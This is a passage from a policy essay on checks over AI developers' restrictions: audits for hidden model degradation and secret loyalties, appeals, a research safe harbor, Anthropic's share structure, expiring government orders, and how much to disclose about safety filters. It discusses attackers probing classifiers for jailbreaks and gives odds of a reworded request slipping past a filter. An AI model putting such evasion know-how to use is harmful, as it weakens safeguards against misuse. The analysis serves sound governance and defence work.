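Hidden degradation is much harder to find. If a secret limit affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected of its own, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 random typical requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The auditor would then have to distinguish one deliberately poor answer from the model's ordinary mistakes.

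An auditor who suspected that the limit covered chip design could test the model on that subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal model completes 80% of chip-design tasks and the weakened one 70%. Running about 300 tasks on each version would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't have the normal version.

Auditors who only question the model can also miss a secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger found, so a serious audit needs access to the training data and the company's internal copies of the model.

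Two developers have promised something close to this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. It adds that at most developers, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish findings, but can't stop anything.

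The law firm Wilson Sonsini says Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether a company complies with the Illinois law, which doesn't cover political slant. The company will hire the auditors, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the company doesn't pay.

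A government that censors models is unlikely to admit auditors. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann want standard public tests of suppressed information and political bias that anyone can run without the developer's cooperation. The tests would cover many countries and measure authoritarian leanings as well as left-wing or right-wing ones. Developers could train their models to pass a fixed test, so the questions would have to keep changing.

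### Appeals and protected research

Abiri proposes an impartial review, with published deadlines, for people who think a decision was wrong. The reviewer should be able to correct the rule as well as the individual result. Correcting the rule often matters more, because a user who needed an answer may have gone elsewhere before the result is corrected.

Reviewing appeals is affordable if the restriction is narrow. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, blocks 0.05% of them, and receives appeals against 1% of those blocks. If each of these 500 appeals takes 15 minutes to review, the service needs about 16 full-time reviewers. If it blocked 5% of requests instead, it would need about 1,600. A duty to hear appeals would therefore give a developer a financial reason to block fewer harmless requests, as long as it couldn't reject all the appeals automatically.

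The company can run the appeals itself, but Abiri thinks this solves only part of the problem. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Such a body can make decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

People won't appeal against a slant in a model's answers if they haven't noticed it. Researchers can find it, but developers may mistake their tests for attacks and suspend their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Attackers would pose as researchers, so a university or another independent body would need to vouch for applicants. The protection could also exclude requests for working weapons instructions, which researchers don't need in order to find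 a political slant.

### Rules for the developer's own staff

Software that requires two people to approve every change would make it harder for an employee to alter a system prompt alone, as xAI says happened with Grok. It would do little against a chief executive who can give orders to both approvers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write a record of each consequential decision before acting on it. The record names who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public gets a summary that identifies the person responsible. The supervisor keeps the objectors' names private so that junior staff can object safely. Parts of a record may stay secret, but not its existence.

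They ask companies to publish these arrangements voluntarily first, and to leave contracts and laws that let outsiders stop a decision for later. This makes it easier for a company to start, but the company can still write down an objection and then ignore it. The record would mainly help afterwards, by showing a court or a journalist that somebody gave a warning and who overruled it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. The law mainly protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer who exposed an order to slant a model's politics.

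### Who governs Anthropic?

A company can also limit its managers' power through its ownership. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out who will control the company afterwards:

| Who holds the votes | What they can decide | Do these shares carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | It elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
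| The seven founders, through one shared vote | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | No, though they also own ordinary shares |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No, though they may own other shares |
| Holders of non-voting shares, mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

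The trust is meant to be independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of its five seats are filled, including one by Ben Bernanke, former head of the Federal Reserve. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company.

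The founders will keep this control with only a small stake. Lichtenberg's share counts imply that together they own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with roughly 2% of the company but a majority in most votes. This control protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to drop a costly safety measure, but it also prevents any group of outside shareholders from outvoting the founders.

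Anthropic's trust is the main check on those who set the company's restrictions, because the directors it elects could replace a chief executive who misused one. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees choose their own successors, and that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, which makes its terms hard to examine.

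The directors would also have to learn about the misuse. Anthropic designed the trust to give its trustees advance notice of certain major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But a change to a classifier or system prompt would rarely reach the board.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. A biologist whom Fable refuses to help can't sue on those grounds and has no vote in the company. Anthropic's structure helps protect its mission from investors, but it gives users less protection against the company itself.

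### Orders that expire, and a choice of providers

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make that power temporary and to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the government used and also cover open-weight models.

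An expiry date is a stronger check on an executive order than a congressional override. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If an order lapses after 30 days unless a judge extends it, officials can still act on the day they discover a danger, but they have to produce evidence within a month. The export controls on Fable lasted less than three weeks, so the developer and its customers also need a way to reach a judge before the 30 days are up. Judges may still defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over Claude.

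Informal pressure is harder to control, because an official who makes a private phone call issues no order that could expire. Congress could require officials to make every request to delay or change a model in writing and to disclose publicly that they made it. A company that depends on federal contracts might still act on a hint, but the official who gave it would be taking a legal risk.

If courts and regulators fail, users can still switch models, unless every available provider obeys the same government. Marciniak recommends interoperability, which would make it easier for customers to move their data and software to another provider. A minimum notice period would protect companies in Windsurf's position. Users can also switch to open-weight models.

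### How much to reveal about a filter

Disclosing a restriction can help attackers get around it, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding its limit on AI development. A developer can avoid much of this conflict between openness and security by deciding separately whether to reveal that a filter exists, what it covers and how it works.

| What the developer could reveal | Example from a biology filter | What an attacker learns | Who should see it |
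|---|---|---|---|
| That the limit exists and has just acted | "A safety filter sent this question to a weaker model" | That this wording failed | Everyone |
| What the limit covers | Help with growing or modifying dangerous pathogens | Usually little | Everyone, with a few details left vague |
| How it detects violations | Thresholds, training examples and the classifier itself | How to test attacks privately until one works | Independent auditors |

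Revealing which subjects the restrictions cover seems to do little to help people get around them. The people who attacked Sharma and colleagues' early classifiers knew exactly which questions they had to get answered and still found no universal jailbreak. A very detailed list could still be dangerous if it pointed attackers to a little-known method, so the public version can describe some subjects broadly.

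The notice does help attackers, but a developer can limit how often they use it. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, independently of the others, someone with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the service suspends the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to 18%. A vaccine researcher could reach that limit innocently, so the service would need a quick review and a way to verify professionals. Attackers can also open new accounts, so the limit is only a partial solution.

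SB 53 already lets a developer black out parts of its published safety documents to protect security or trade secrets. The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would work for classifiers and system prompts.

### Three cases

A classifier against bioweapons easily meets the second condition, a legitimate aim. To meet the first, the developer can publish the subjects the classifier blocks and tell users when it acts, as Anthropic does. The third condition, proportionality, is harder to meet. Fable's filter was disproportionate at launch, when it caught even school coursework. Avoiding a delay to the whole model's release could justify such a crude filter for a few weeks, but not for a year.

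The August repair brought the classifier much closer to passing. Auditors should still check how many dangerous requests it misses, because Anthropic hasn't published that rate. Researchers whom Anthropic refuses to verify should be able to appeal to someone outside the company. With those additions, the classifier would be a good example of a strict restriction that meets the standard.

Secretly degrading Fable for Anthropic's rivals fails the test. Users couldn't tell when the limit applied. The decision served two aims, slowing dangerous AI development, which may be legitimate, and protecting Anthropic's market share, which isn't. It fails most clearly on necessity, because a milder measure was possible. The visible limit that soon replaced the secret one stops more harmless requests, but it is milder because it doesn't mislead anyone.

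An outside audit would probably have missed this limit. A duty to notify users would have prohibited it before release, and a written record of the decision might have shown how much commercial advantage mattered. Anthropic could then have defended its safety reason with evidence from the time.

The third case, which the American release scheme makes possible, is a secret list of partners who get a powerful model before everyone else. Giving defenders time to repair their software is a legitimate aim and may require a short delay for everyone else. But the government hasn't published its framework, so nobody outside can tell whether it is choosing hospitals or political allies. The scheme therefore fails the first condition, even if every choice so far has been sensible.

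Officials could publish the selection criteria, the number of partners and the date when exclusive access ends without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses. Publishing the partners' names is riskier, since attackers might try to steal access from a small water company. The government could name the largest partners first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and release the other names once the model is public. Until then, an independent inspector and members of both parties in Congress could see the full list. Rejected applicants would get written reasons that they could challenge in court. A campaign committee would also find out if its opponent had received the model first.
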